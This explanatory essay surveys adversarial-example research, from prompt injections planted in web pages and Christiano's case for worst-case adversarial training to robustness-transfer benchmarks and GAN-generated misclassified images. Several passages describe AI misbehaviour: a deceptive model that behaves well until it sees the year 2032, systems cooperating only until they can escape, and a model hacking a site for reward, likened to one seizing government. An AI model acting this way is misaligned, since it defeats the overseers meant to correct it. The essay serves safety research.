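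There are signs that sophisticated attacks are becoming easier to carry out. In 2026 Google searched an archive of the public web for prompt injections, instructions that somebody plants in a page so that an AI system reading it will obey them. Most were simple, such as pranks or attempts to promote a business, and Google saw few of the advanced techniques that researchers had published the year before. But the number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects their scale and sophistication to grow. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that another company, Forcepoint, found the same templates on several websites, which it took as a sign of organized tools.

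Attackers are also getting help from AI. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a criminal group's working attack on a previously unknown software flaw, and Google believes the group used an AI model to develop it. This was a conventional software attack rather than an adversarial example, so the evidence is indirect. But attacking a malware detector also takes software engineering. In a 2022 exchange that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce, Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious signature takes more effort than the optimization. AI models have since greatly reduced the effort that such software engineering takes.

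Stronger attackers are a good reason to test against people who know the model and adapt to its defences, but not to bring back the perturbation budget, because an attacker with more skill and computing power has no more need than a spammer to keep changes small. The security position's reliance on learning from attacks is a harder problem. The makers of a spam filter can accept some missed messages while they study them and retrain the filter. Where a single failure would be intolerable, defenders who wait to see what attackers do will learn too late.

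## The alignment case for counting every possible input

In February 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that if a powerful machine-learning system fails catastrophically, it may do irreversible damage before anyone can step in. Developers therefore need to know that it will never fail too badly, even on unfamiliar inputs and even with a small probability. It doesn't matter who might supply the bad input or whether they would make the effort. Christiano thought the difficulty of meeting this standard was one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI built with existing methods might prove impossible.

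### Why a good average is not enough

In *Learning with catastrophes*, first posted in 2016, Christiano had already defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that people will not accept it even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. If a car did this on one trip in ten million, its average performance would be almost the same as that of a car that never did it, so training for average performance would barely distinguish the two.

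Christiano accepts that retraining can handle rare errors as long as developers can tolerate a small share of them. Retraining stops working if the error is a decision to dismantle the mechanism for correcting errors.

Small probabilities also add up. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that a model answering a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, will produce one such output a day on average. They sent 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to five safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it answered each one 10,000 times with some randomness, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

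An automated judge graded these answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag about 63% of the requests at least once over 10,000 attempts at each. But it flagged only 17.9% of the requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms probably do not explain most of the increase. When a model's answers are partly random, a tester cannot show that an input is safe by trying it once.

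### Malign and benign failures

Ruling out every mistake on every input is unrealistic, and Christiano did not propose it. He distinguished benign failures from malign ones. In a benign failure, the system meets a situation it cannot handle and performs badly. It may behave erratically or in a way that serves an attacker, as flawed ordinary software can. In a malign failure, the system keeps acting competently but pursues a goal that nobody intended.

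A classifier that labels a cat as guacamole has failed benignly. Christiano thought benign failures could still be very dangerous where the stakes were high, but that eliminating them in the worst case was neither necessary nor possible. Malign failures worried him more because they consistently favour the system's goals over people's, but they also seemed less likely and perhaps possible to rule out. He therefore counts more inputs than the security position does, but fewer kinds of failure. Most of A_u, the set of all unrestricted adversarial examples, would hardly concern him, because mislabelling a picture is rarely a malign failure.

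Christiano was optimistic about malign failures because gradient descent makes a network competent at what it does during training, so a malign failure has to draw on abilities that the network also uses there. Someone who could see how the network works on ordinary training data might therefore notice that its good behaviour depends on some condition. Christiano imagined aliens who train humans to solve mathematical problems. The humans always cooperate, so tests of their behaviour reveal nothing wrong. If the aliens could read the humans' thoughts, they might discover that the humans cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise, and would stop as soon as they saw a chance to escape.

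Christiano acknowledged that the distinction is not always clear. Suppose a system predicts what people want and then searches for the plan that best satisfies its prediction. A slightly wrong prediction looks like a benign error, but a capable search may find the plan that exploits that error most. Learned reward models raise the same concern.

Malign failures have also become less hypothetical since 2018. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano compares a model that tries to get reward by hacking into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, with one that would try to take over the US government. He thinks the second is similar behaviour from a smarter model, so nothing conceptually surprising has to change between them.

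### An adversary and an overseer

Christiano's basic method is adversarial training without a perturbation budget. An adversary, which may be an AI model, searches for any input that makes the system cause a catastrophe. An overseer examines the input and output together and decides whether the adversary has succeeded. The developers then train the system on the failures. They want a model that never produces an output the overseer would consider catastrophically bad. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* follows Christiano in calling this requirement acceptability.

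*Learning with catastrophes* begins with an idealized procedure. Before each real task, the developers run the system in every possible environment. If any run ends in catastrophe, they add its record to the training data with a reward of −1 (ordinary rewards range from 0 to 1) and start again. A system that can learn the task will eventually pass. In practice, nobody could test every environment, because there are too many. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, for example, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible 100-word messages.

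Christiano therefore replaces the exhaustive search with a game. An adversary controls the environment and earns a reward when the system causes a catastrophe. Each time the adversary wins, the developers train the system on the result. Once the adversary fails a set number of times in a row, the developers let the system attempt the real task, hoping that if a trained adversary could not cause a catastrophe, the real environment will not either.

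A participant in a discussion of Christiano's research agenda wrote the objective roughly as

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim p}\big[f(o, \pi(o))\big] - \max_{o \in O} c(o, \pi(o))$$

where π is the system's policy, which turns an observation o into an action, f measures how well the action does the job, and c measures how catastrophic it is. The first term is an average over the observations the system usually receives, whose distribution is p. The second is the worst case over the set O of all possible observations. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues also looks for a worst case, but only within ε of each training image, and it uses the same loss for every kind of error.

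The overseer has to consider the input as well as the output, as Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, explained in a comment on *Learning with catastrophes*. For any disaster, there is some environment that produces it whatever the system does. An earthquake, for example, can destroy a bridge that an AI system designed well. If the overseer judged only by outcomes, no system could pass, so the overseer has to ask whether the system's own decision was catastrophically bad. Shah concluded that the method would prevent only the catastrophes that the system could have foreseen.

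Christiano also required the observations to be plausible, meaning that people have a right to expect the system to handle them. So even his version limits the inputs, though not by their distance from a known example. Oversight is also hard, because a powerful system might take a catastrophic action that looks harmless to a person. Christiano wanted the overseer to be a team of humans and AI systems more capable than the system under training, but nobody yet knew how to guarantee that.

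### When searching harder finds little more

A model may still fail on some inputs even if a search finds no failures. Christiano illustrated this by supposing that the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. The 16th then takes about 18 hours and the 17th about 36, so developers who search for one day find 16 failures. With a million times more computing power, they find only about 20 more, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million.

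These numbers are an illustration. Christiano did not estimate how fast real searches slow down, but his conclusion does not depend on the exact rate. The world in which a system operates is far more complex than its training, so the system will probably fail in some ways that the developers never found.

Measurements on language models support part of this. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each of many queries was to produce a particular bad output, such as instructions for making chlorine gas. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as the number of queries grew, so they could use a small sample to forecast the highest probability in a much larger one. Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. But they tested samples at most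 a thousand times larger than the original, and they assumed that the later queries would be of the same kind as the earlier ones.

Jones and colleagues also point out that an optimizer searching for failures can find some too rare ever to occur in practice, and can miss others because it searches the wrong kind of input or gets stuck. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) adds that finding an input that triggers a failure does not show how often the failure happens. These are serious objections to counting every possible input if inputs arrive more or less at random. A failure with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ per query would almost certainly never happen, even with billions of queries a day. The objections are much weaker if something is selecting the inputs, because Goodfellow argued that rare errors can still be easy to find.

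### Searches that nobody intends

The adversary in Christiano's game is a testing tool, but people may also end up searching for a deployed system's mistakes without meaning to attack it. Olsson observed that this can happen whenever a selection process has bad incentives, such as when someone tests thousands of inputs to find which get the most clicks or earn the most money.

Suppose a website's staff write 5,000 versions of an advertisement and use a model to reject misleading ones. The model wrongly accepts one version in 1,000 on average, and those versions happen to get the most clicks. A version chosen at random would have a 0.1% chance of being one of them. If the staff try all 5,000 and keep the most popular, they have a 99.3% chance of choosing one. Nobody was looking for the model's mistakes, and the staff may not know it made any.

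Training can do the same when one AI system learns from another's feedback. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* notes that the "adversary" may then be "a relatively stupid optimization process like SGD" (stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks).

Some failures can occur without anyone searching for the input that triggers them. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Users would then trigger the failure through ordinary use. Testers can fake a date, but a capable model might wait for evidence that they cannot fake. Christiano and others have therefore proposed letting the adversary describe a situation in a pseudo-input instead of constructing it.

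### How many images does a budget cover?

Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, offered a numerical argument for looking beyond the perturbation budget. The paper, which Christiano co-wrote, estimates what share of all possible images lies within the budget of at least one ImageNet test image. It assumes images of 229 by 229 pixels, each with 256 possible brightness values, and lets an attacker change each pixel by up to 16 levels, which leaves about 32 values per pixel. With 40,152 test images, the share is at most

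$$\frac{40{,}152 \times 32^{229^2}}{256^{229^2}} = 40{,}152 \times \left(\frac{32}{256}\right)^{229^2} \approx 10^{-47{,}354}$$

The paper gives the answer as 10⁻⁴⁴⁹⁴, which does not follow from its formula. The correct figure is smaller, so the error does not affect the paper's conclusion that the budget covers a vanishingly small share of images.

However, the size of the share proves little, because nearly all the images outside the budget are noise. If every pixel gets a random brightness, the result is almost certain to look like television static. Noise has no correct label, so a classifier cannot mislabel it and it is not in A_u. The same formula also puts about 10⁷⁸'⁹³⁶ images inside the budget, vastly more than all the photographs ever taken.

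A better measure would be the share of recognizable images within the budget, but nobody knows how to count those. The budget excludes ordinary changes such as a one-pixel shift, which is stronger evidence that it leaves out important images. Noise could matter more for a system that takes actions, since some actions would be disastrous regardless of the input.

### Can anyone know that no failures remain?

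Shah agreed that worst-case performance was worth pursuing but doubted that any of Christiano's techniques could guarantee it. With adversarial training, developers have to find every way a system could fail, because missing one is enough for a catastrophe. Shah thought an adversary with enough extra information might find them all, but that it would be "very hard to knowably meet this standard".

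Christiano also considered two other kinds of technique, verification and transparency, and Shah had doubts about both. Verification would prove that no input leads to catastrophe, but it needs a precise definition of catastrophe, which nobody can write down. Christiano suggested using an AI model of the overseer as the definition, and Shah expected this to require far more computing than training did. Christiano replied that the extra computing might be small if avoiding catastrophe was easy compared with the task itself, and Shah accepted that the amount of computing was not a clear obstacle. Transparency, meaning methods for understanding a network's internal workings, could reveal some dangers, but Shah saw no way to guarantee it would reveal them all. Shah still supported research on all three kinds of technique because each could remove some failures.

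Christiano gave his main reason for hope in the separate discussion of his research agenda. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, had argued there that trained networks would contain "weird squiggles", odd errors like those that adversarial examples expose, and that more computing power would not remove them. Christiano replied that a network can avoid catastrophe without matching people's intentions exactly, because the system can leave an extremely wide safety margin.

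A system that must label every dose of a drug as fatal or not has to put the boundary in exactly the right place, but a system that must never give a fatal dose can refuse anything above a tenth of the fatal amount. Even if that cutoff is off by half, no one gets a fatal dose. An image classifier that must label every image correctly has no such margin, because many images lie close to the boundary between two labels.

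Christiano's hope requires that a model can leave this margin without its task becoming much harder, and that developers can train it to do so. Ziegler and colleagues (2022) tried a small version of this, using a classifier to block a language model's story continuations if someone was injured in them. People, some using a special software tool, searched for failures to train the classifier on. The researchers could set very conservative thresholds, which is encouraging for the first condition. But an injury in a story is far easier to define than a catastrophic action in the world.

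Another participant in the discussion questioned whether a margin would be possible in more ambitious work. If an AI system helps prevent a nuclear war, avoiding catastrophe is part of nearly every decision, so it cannot be a separate, simpler requirement. Splitting the work into many small decisions helps if the errors are independent, but a system with a mistaken picture of the world may make the same error repeatedly.

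The wide margin addresses Yudkowsky's argument better than Shah's. It gives developers an easier target but does not show when they have reached it. It could still make testing more informative, because the adversary can count any action inside the margin as a failure, and such actions should be more common than actual catastrophes.

*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), addresses the problem of undiscovered failures more directly. It proposes estimating the probability of catastrophe from the network's structure, without having to find an input that causes one. Suppose a catastrophic action requires 20 internal features to be active together, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling.

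The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If the 20 features always switch on together, the probability is 1%. A deceptive model's features might well do this, since one judgement that it is no longer in training could activate them all. ARC's methods would have to detect such connections, and they have not yet outperformed simpler methods. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared four methods on eight kinds of input, and the best two relied on sampling.

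Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026 and still regards undiscovered failures as a central problem. In *Returning to ARC*, he writes that nobody understands why a neural network works, so nobody knows which changes to its inputs might make it stop working. He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals by then.

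## Does robustness to small perturbations carry over to other changes?

Adversarial training within a perturbation budget would help even against attackers who ignore the budget if the resulting robustness carried over to other kinds of change. Researchers test this by training a network against one kind of change and attacking it with another. Usually some robustness carries over, but much less than one would expect from a leaderboard score, and in some experiments the training makes the network more vulnerable to the other kind.

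### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested one of the simplest alternatives, rotating and shifting the image. They rotated each image by up to 30 degrees and shifted it by up to about a tenth of its width and height, which is three pixels for CIFAR-10 and for MNIST's handwritten digits. Each change is defined by only an angle and two shifts, so they could try 775 combinations on each image. They counted the network as correct on an image only if it classified all 775 versions correctly.

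Under combined rotations and shifts, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network fell from 92.6% accuracy to 2.8%. A network adversarially trained against L∞ perturbations fell from 80.2% to 6.0%, so its training helped very little. On MNIST, the training made the network less robust to these changes. The ordinary network kept 26.0% accuracy and the L∞-trained one only 1.2%. Shifts caused most of this gap. Under shifts alone, the ordinary network kept 89.8% accuracy and the L∞-trained one 34.1%, while the two did about equally well under rotations alone.

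These failures are easy to find without a gradient. Trying ten random combinations of rotation and shift per image cut both CIFAR-10 networks to about 20% accuracy. A gradient attack, usually the stronger tool, reduced the ordinary network's accuracy only to 62.7%, because the loss varies irregularly with the angle and shifts, and the search gets stuck. A tester who used only the gradient attack would have greatly overestimated the network's robustness.

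Networks can learn to resist these changes if they train on them. Engstrom and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on the worst of ten random transformations of each image, which raised its accuracy against all 775 combinations to 69.2%. Accuracy reached about 82% when they also trained on a slightly wider range of transformations and classified each test image by a vote over several randomly transformed copies.

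### Why robustness can fail to transfer

Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore the changes used in training, but the easiest way to do that may not work against other changes. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) found such a shortcut in an MNIST network trained with an L∞ budget of 0.3, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Most pixels in MNIST images are black, and the network's first layer had learned to discard brightness below a threshold. This filter removes almost all of the effect of brightening black pixels by up to 0.3, but an attacker with an L2 budget of 2 can turn four black pixels white, which puts them above the threshold. The network's accuracy under L2 attacks was 11.3%, only slightly better than the 8.5% of an undefended network.

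Tramèr and Boneh also proved that resisting one kind of change can rule out resisting another. Their proof uses the L1 norm, the sum of the sizes of the individual changes. Suppose a classifier has to tell class +1 from class −1. One strong feature almost always equals the class. Each of 10,000 weak features averages 0.03 for class +1 and −0.03 for class −1 but varies randomly by about 1. A single weak feature is nearly useless, but the sum of all 10,000 identifies the class 99.9% of the time.

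An L∞ budget of 0.06 lets an attacker shift every weak feature enough to reverse their sum, while the strong feature hardly moves. With an L1 budget of 2, an attacker can instead reverse the strong feature but has little effect on the sum. If the classifier receives an input whose strong feature indicates +1 and whose weak features indicate −1, the input could be a +1 example after the L∞ attack or a −1 example after the L1 attack. Nothing in the input distinguishes the two cases, so any label the classifier gives will be wrong in one of them. Averaged over both attacks, no classifier can be more accurate than random guessing.

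A similar theorem covers L∞ changes combined with rotations and shifts, which is consistent with the MNIST result of Engstrom and colleagues. The theorems show that such a conflict can exist, but not how severe it is in practice, because real images are far more complicated than this example.

### Training against several changes at once

The conflict was milder on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and Boneh attacked each training image in several ways and trained on the version that did the most damage. A network trained only against L∞ changes of 4/255 kept 71.0% accuracy against them. When the attacker could choose, for each image, between an L∞ change and a rotation with a shift, that network's accuracy fell to 8.7%, while a network trained against both kept 65.7%.

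Then they let the attacker mix the two, such as by using half the allowed rotation and half the allowed L∞ change. Accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%, and for a similar MNIST network from 83.8% to 62.6%. A defender who has trained against every attack on a list may therefore still be vulnerable to combinations of them. Adding attacks to the list also requires more computation, and *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that in the simplest versions of the method, the computation grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

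Newer work outside image classification also finds that robustness depends on which attacks a model was trained on. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) trained detectors of AI-manipulated images on a mixture of attacks, and leaving out any one of them made attacks more successful. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tested a text-message filter that was built on the language model BERT and trained on an attack that inserts extra characters. Against five similar attacks, this filter came within 2.3 percentage points of one trained on the full set of attacks. Against homoglyphs, which replace letters with near-identical ones from other alphabets, it was 19.8 points behind.

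The filter receives a homoglyph as a different symbol, even though a reader barely notices the change. Whether robustness carries over from one change to another here seems to depend on how similar the two are in the form the model receives, which may have little to do with how similar they look to a person.

### Attacks the defender has not seen

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, ran a larger comparison on 100 ImageNet classes, with 32 attacks of five types: L∞, L2, L1, elastic warping, and changes to the numbers a JPEG file uses to store a picture. Models trained against L2 attacks were slightly less accurate under L∞ attacks than models trained against L∞, but more accurate under the other types. Training against strong warps made models more resistant to strong warps and less resistant to everything else. The researchers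 tested each type at many sizes, because a single badly chosen size can make one attack look much stronger than another.

In the 2023 version of a follow-up, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, turned this approach into a benchmark called ImageNet-UA. It comes with nineteen attacks outside the usual norms, eighteen of them new. Each attack adds a recognizable distortion to the image, and projected gradient descent adjusts the details. The snow attack controls the brightness of individual flakes, for instance, and the kaleidoscope attack lays coloured polygons over the picture. Defenders may not train on the attacks in the test. The score, UA2, is a network's average accuracy over eight core attacks:

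$$\text{UA2} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{A} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \epsilon_A, f)$$

where f is the network and ε_A limits how strong the distortion from attack A may be. People correctly labelled 91.2% of the attacked images, compared with 95.4% of unaltered ones, so most of the original labels still applied.

The table shows accuracy for six of the networks. ResNet-50 is the oldest design. DINOv2 learned from a very large collection of unlabeled images. The column without JPEG averages accuracy over the other seven attacks.

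| Network and training | Unaltered images | L∞ attack, 4/255 | UA2 | Without JPEG | Worst of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, L∞ training, 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, L2 training, 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 10.2% | 0.3% |
| ViT-base, L∞ training, 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 22.0% | 8.1% |
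| ConvNeXt-V2-large, undefended | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 21.9% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, undefended | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 29.6% | 14.2% |

Some robustness clearly transfers. L2 and L∞ adversarial training each raised ResNet-50's score from 1.6% to at least 10%, although neither involved snow or polygons. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as the better baseline, but its lead comes entirely from the JPEG attack, where it scored 39.7% and L∞ training scored 6.9%. The JPEG attack is also norm-bounded, but the bound applies to the numbers in the compressed file instead of the pixels. On the other seven attacks, both methods score about 10%.

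Several methods did better than ordinary adversarial training on a CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark. Meta Noise Generation, which learns what noise to add during training to resist attacks under several norms at once, scored 51.1%, the highest of the specialized methods. The best norm-trained network in the same comparison scored 39.8%. Adding PixMix, which blends training images with other pictures, raised an L∞-trained network from 41.4% to 47.4%. Networks trained on a much larger set of computer-generated images also reached about 51%.

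This partial success may be partly because some images are easy to classify under almost any distortion. In Tramèr and Boneh's experiments, networks trained against several attacks tended to resist either all of them or none on a given image. Salvatore and colleagues' measurements suggest that adversarial training may also change what a network treats as a cat or a dog more generally.

### A budget based on perception

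If pixel distances are the problem, a defender could keep the budget but measure it differently. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, limited how different the altered image looks, using a neural network to estimate this. They feed both images to the network, collect its internal activations into a long list of numbers φ, and compute

$$d(x_1, x_2) = \|\phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2)\|_2$$

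In a test of the measure, people saw pairs of images for one second each and said whether the two were the same. Across attacks, the average distance between the images correlated strongly with the share of people who saw a difference (r = 0.94).

Laidlaw and colleagues then ran adversarial training within this perceptual budget and tested the network on five kinds of attack not used in training: L∞, L2, JPEG, warping and recolouring. On 100 ImageNet classes, the network withstood all five on 32.5% of images, compared with 12.3% after L2 training and 0.5% after L∞ training. They explain that distortions which look equally strong can have very different L2 sizes. An L2 budget large enough to cover them all would ruin the training, whereas their perceptual distances are similar enough for one moderate budget to work.

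However, their own strongest perceptual attack reduced the same network's accuracy to 2.4%. The network had been trained on a faster version of this attack, so it was not robust even to the broader class of changes the method was designed for.

Perceptual training's advantage over L2 training was also much smaller on ImageNet-UA's attacks. In their detailed results for 100 classes, Kaufmann and colleagues report scores of 26.2% for perceptual training and 25.0% for the best L2-trained network, though their main text gives the best norm-trained score as 22.6%. They picked the best L2-trained network from a range of training budgets, which may explain some of the difference. Adding a penalty for variation in the network's high-level features raised perceptual training's score to 29.5%.

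Laidlaw and colleagues distinguish their threat model from the unrestricted one. Theirs covers only imperceptible changes to natural images. It excludes large stickers that leave the object recognizable and pictures made from scratch.

### Larger and pretrained models

In Kaufmann and colleagues' results, scale and better pretraining raised UA2 even without adversarial training. Among ConvNeXt-V2 networks, it rose from 9.8% with 28.6 million parameters to 19.1% with 198 million. The earlier ConvNeXt-V1 design, without the newer pretraining, scored 10.6% at the larger size. With the JPEG attack excluded, the undefended ConvNeXt-V2-large does as well as the adversarially trained ViT-base, even though the standard L∞ attack reduces its accuracy to zero.

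The ConvNeXt is larger and has a different design, so the two results are not directly comparable. At a similar size, L∞ training raised a ConvNeXt's score from 9.7% to 22.3%. Robustness to small perturbations is therefore one of several ways a network can score higher on these attacks.

DINOv2's top score of 27.7% may be too high. The eight core attacks use the same basic search as the L∞ attack, and that search overestimated DINOv2's L∞ robustness. The model's accuracy was 15.3% under the L∞ attack but fell to 0.0% when Kaufmann and colleagues switched to stronger attacks from AutoAttack.

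More recent work has applied adversarial training to models that handle both images and text. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) used it while pretraining CLIP, which matches pictures with descriptions, and while training LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures. The resulting models resisted attacks far better than those based on ordinary CLIP, which the paper calls "completely non-robust". But these tests again limited the attacker to a fixed radius, so they show that large models can learn to resist small perturbations, but not whether that robustness transfers to other changes. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tests L∞-trained models on six datasets with a wider set of 23 perturbation types, but the 12 adversarial types are all norm-bounded.

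Vision-language models also have failures that robustness to small perturbations probably would not prevent. For example, the Microsoft testers used harmful instructions written on an image, which a more robust image system would, if anything, read better.

### When the attacker has no budget

Even ImageNet-UA starts from a photograph and limits the strength of each distortion, so its results are stronger evidence that a model is vulnerable than that it is robust. If people can still label the altered image, a model's error on it is an unrestricted adversarial example. A correct answer shows only that one search, for one kind of distortion, failed to produce an error on that image.

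UA2 also averages accuracy over attacks, while a real attacker can choose the most effective one. The L2-trained ResNet-50 averages 13.9% across the eight attacks but scores 0.3% under the kaleidoscope attack, so its accuracy against an attacker who can use any of the eight is at most 0.3%. The same upper limit for the adversarially trained ViT-base is 8.1%, and an attacker who combines distortions or invents new ones could push accuracy lower.

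Adversarial training may help an attacker who only guesses. When Kaufmann and colleagues applied the distortions with random settings instead of optimized ones, the undefended ResNet-50 kept 55.2% accuracy, the L2-trained one 43.2% and the L∞-trained one 40.6%. The trained networks did worse mainly because they make more mistakes on unaltered images. This supports Gilmer and colleagues' warning about defences that raise ordinary error, while the results with optimized settings suggest that training on small perturbations gives some protection against optimized attacks.

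Robust accuracy within a budget is also weak evidence that a network categorizes things as people do, and an unrestricted attacker can exploit any disagreement. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title from networks trained on ImageNet with an L∞ budget of 4/255. Other work finds that such training can make a network ignore changes that alter the correct answer.

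These results fit Carlini and colleagues' prediction that a model that fails on small perturbations will also fail on more realistic attacks. ConvNeXt-V2-large fails completely under the L∞ attack and misclassifies about four in five of the images in ImageNet-UA. But better accuracy under small perturbations does not bring a network close to safety. The adversarially trained ViT-base gets 57.1% of images right under the L∞ attack, yet it still misclassifies more than half of the images in ImageNet-UA.

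## Making natural-looking failures with generative models and semantic edits

Every attack in ImageNet-UA distorts an existing photograph. An attacker who can submit any input could instead use an image generator to make new pictures, and search for one that the target model mislabels. These pictures have no labelled original, so the attacker takes the correct label from the instruction given to the generator, assuming, for example, that a generator told to draw a 3 has drawn a 3.

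### Searching for a 3 that a model reads as a 5

Song and colleagues built their attack on a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers z, called the latent vector, into an image. The discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones, while the generator learns to make images that the discriminator mistakes for real. In the version they used, the generator also receives a class label y, and an auxiliary classifier learns to recognize the classes. After training, the generator should draw a 3 whenever y is 3, while z determines everything else, such as the slant and thickness of the strokes.

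The attack leaves the generator and the target model unchanged and searches over z. It follows the gradient back through the target model and then through the generator, which shows how each number in z should change to lower a loss with three parts:

$$L(z) = L_0(z) + \lambda_1 L_1(z) + \lambda_2 L_2(z)$$

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the last two parts count. L₀ measures how far the target model f is from giving the wrong label that the attacker wants:

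$$L_0(z) = -\log f\big(y_{\text{target}} \mid g(z, y_{\text{source}})\big)$$

Here g is the generator, y_source is the class it should generate, and y_target is the wrong label. If the attacker wants a 3 that the model classifies as a 5, L₀ is about 4.6 when the model's confidence in the label 5 is 1%, and about 0.1 when it is 90%.

L₁ keeps the search near a random starting vector z⁰:

$$L_1(z) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\big(0,\; |z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon\big)$$

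Each of the m numbers in z can move by up to ε without adding to the loss, but any further movement adds to it. Unlike the usual perturbation budget, this tolerance applies to the latent vector, and the starting point is random rather than a test image. Song and colleagues included it for variety, because the search might otherwise end at the same image of a 3 every time.

L₂ is small when the auxiliary classifier c still recognizes the picture as a 3:

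$$L_2(z) = -\log c\big(y_{\text{source}} \mid g(z, y_{\text{source}})\big)$$

Without it, the search could lower L₀ by finding a z for which the generator draws an actual 5. The safeguard works only if c and the target model tend to make different mistakes, as Song and colleagues hypothesized. They therefore had five online workers label each image or mark it as showing no valid digit, and used the majority vote as the ground-truth label.

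### Why the certificates still hold

Song and colleagues first attacked two MNIST networks with certified defences. For each digit and each network, they generated 1,000 images that the network misclassified. People saw the intended digit in 86.6% of the images that fooled the first network and 88.8% of those that fooled the second. According to the networks' certificates, no attack limited to an L∞ distance of 0.1 could succeed on more than 35.0% of images for the first network or 5.8% for the second.

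These percentages measure different things. The 5.8% is the share of ordinary MNIST images for which the certificate does not rule out a small change that fools the network. The 88.8% is the share of misclassified generated images that people judged to show the intended digit. It is not the network's error rate, and the same network labels 98.2% of unaltered test digits correctly. The 88.8% figure also varies a lot by digit. People accepted about 96% of the 8s but only 57.3% of the 1s, so the attack failed on more than four in ten of the intended 1s.

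The certificates remain valid because each one covers only the images within 0.1 of a particular test image. A newly drawn 3 has its strokes in slightly different places, so some pixels that are black in one image are white in the other, a change of nearly 1. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2019) checked this for ten images from a similar attack, chosen because they resembled the training data. Even so, the smallest L∞ distance to any training image was 0.838. Song and colleagues say they did not break the defences, since they used a different threat model. In their terms, the certificates limit A_p, and the attack found members of A_u outside it.

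Song and colleagues also tested whether pixel attacks with a larger budget could succeed as often as the generated images. Projected gradient descent needed budgets of 0.31 and 0.2 to reach about the same success rates against the two networks. When people saw one of the resulting images next to a real digit, they picked out the altered one 92.9% and 87.6% of the time. For the generated images, the figures were 76.8% and 78.2%, where 50% would mean people could not tell the difference. The generated digits therefore looked more natural, but people could still usually spot them.

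The attack worked about as well against adversarially trained classifiers, this time aiming for a specific wrong label. Its success rate, again measured as the share of images that people gave the intended correct label, was 85.2% on MNIST, 84.2% on photographs of house numbers and 91.1% on classifying faces as male or female.

An attacker without access to the model would gain much less. Song and colleagues tested other networks on the digits that had fooled the adversarially trained MNIST network and that people had confirmed. A network of the same design without adversarial training labelled 95.1% of them correctly, so most were not unusually hard to read. The search had found weaknesses specific to one trained network. Adding pixel noise of up to 0.3 made the images transfer better, reducing the accuracy of the network without adversarial training to 78.3%.

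### Training the generator to attack

Song and colleagues' generator is trained without any information about the target model, so the attack can find only failures that the generator can already produce. Dunn and colleagues removed this limit by continuing to train the generator, rewarding it both for realistic images and for images that fool the target model.

The goals of realism and fooling the model conflicted. When they trained a generator from scratch on both, the gradients of the two losses came to point in almost opposite directions, so each step towards fooling the model made the images less realistic. They therefore started from a generator that already produced realistic images, and designed the combined loss so that the reward for fooling the model shrinks once an image has fooled it. They also used the combined loss on only a random fraction of training steps, called the attack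 rate, and trained for realism alone on the rest. A higher attack rate produces more misclassified images but lowers image quality.

Against the stronger of the two certified defences, people saw the intended digit in 80% of the images that fooled the network, compared with 88.8% for Song and colleagues. The fine-tuned generator is faster, though, because it produces each new attack in one pass instead of through hundreds of search steps.

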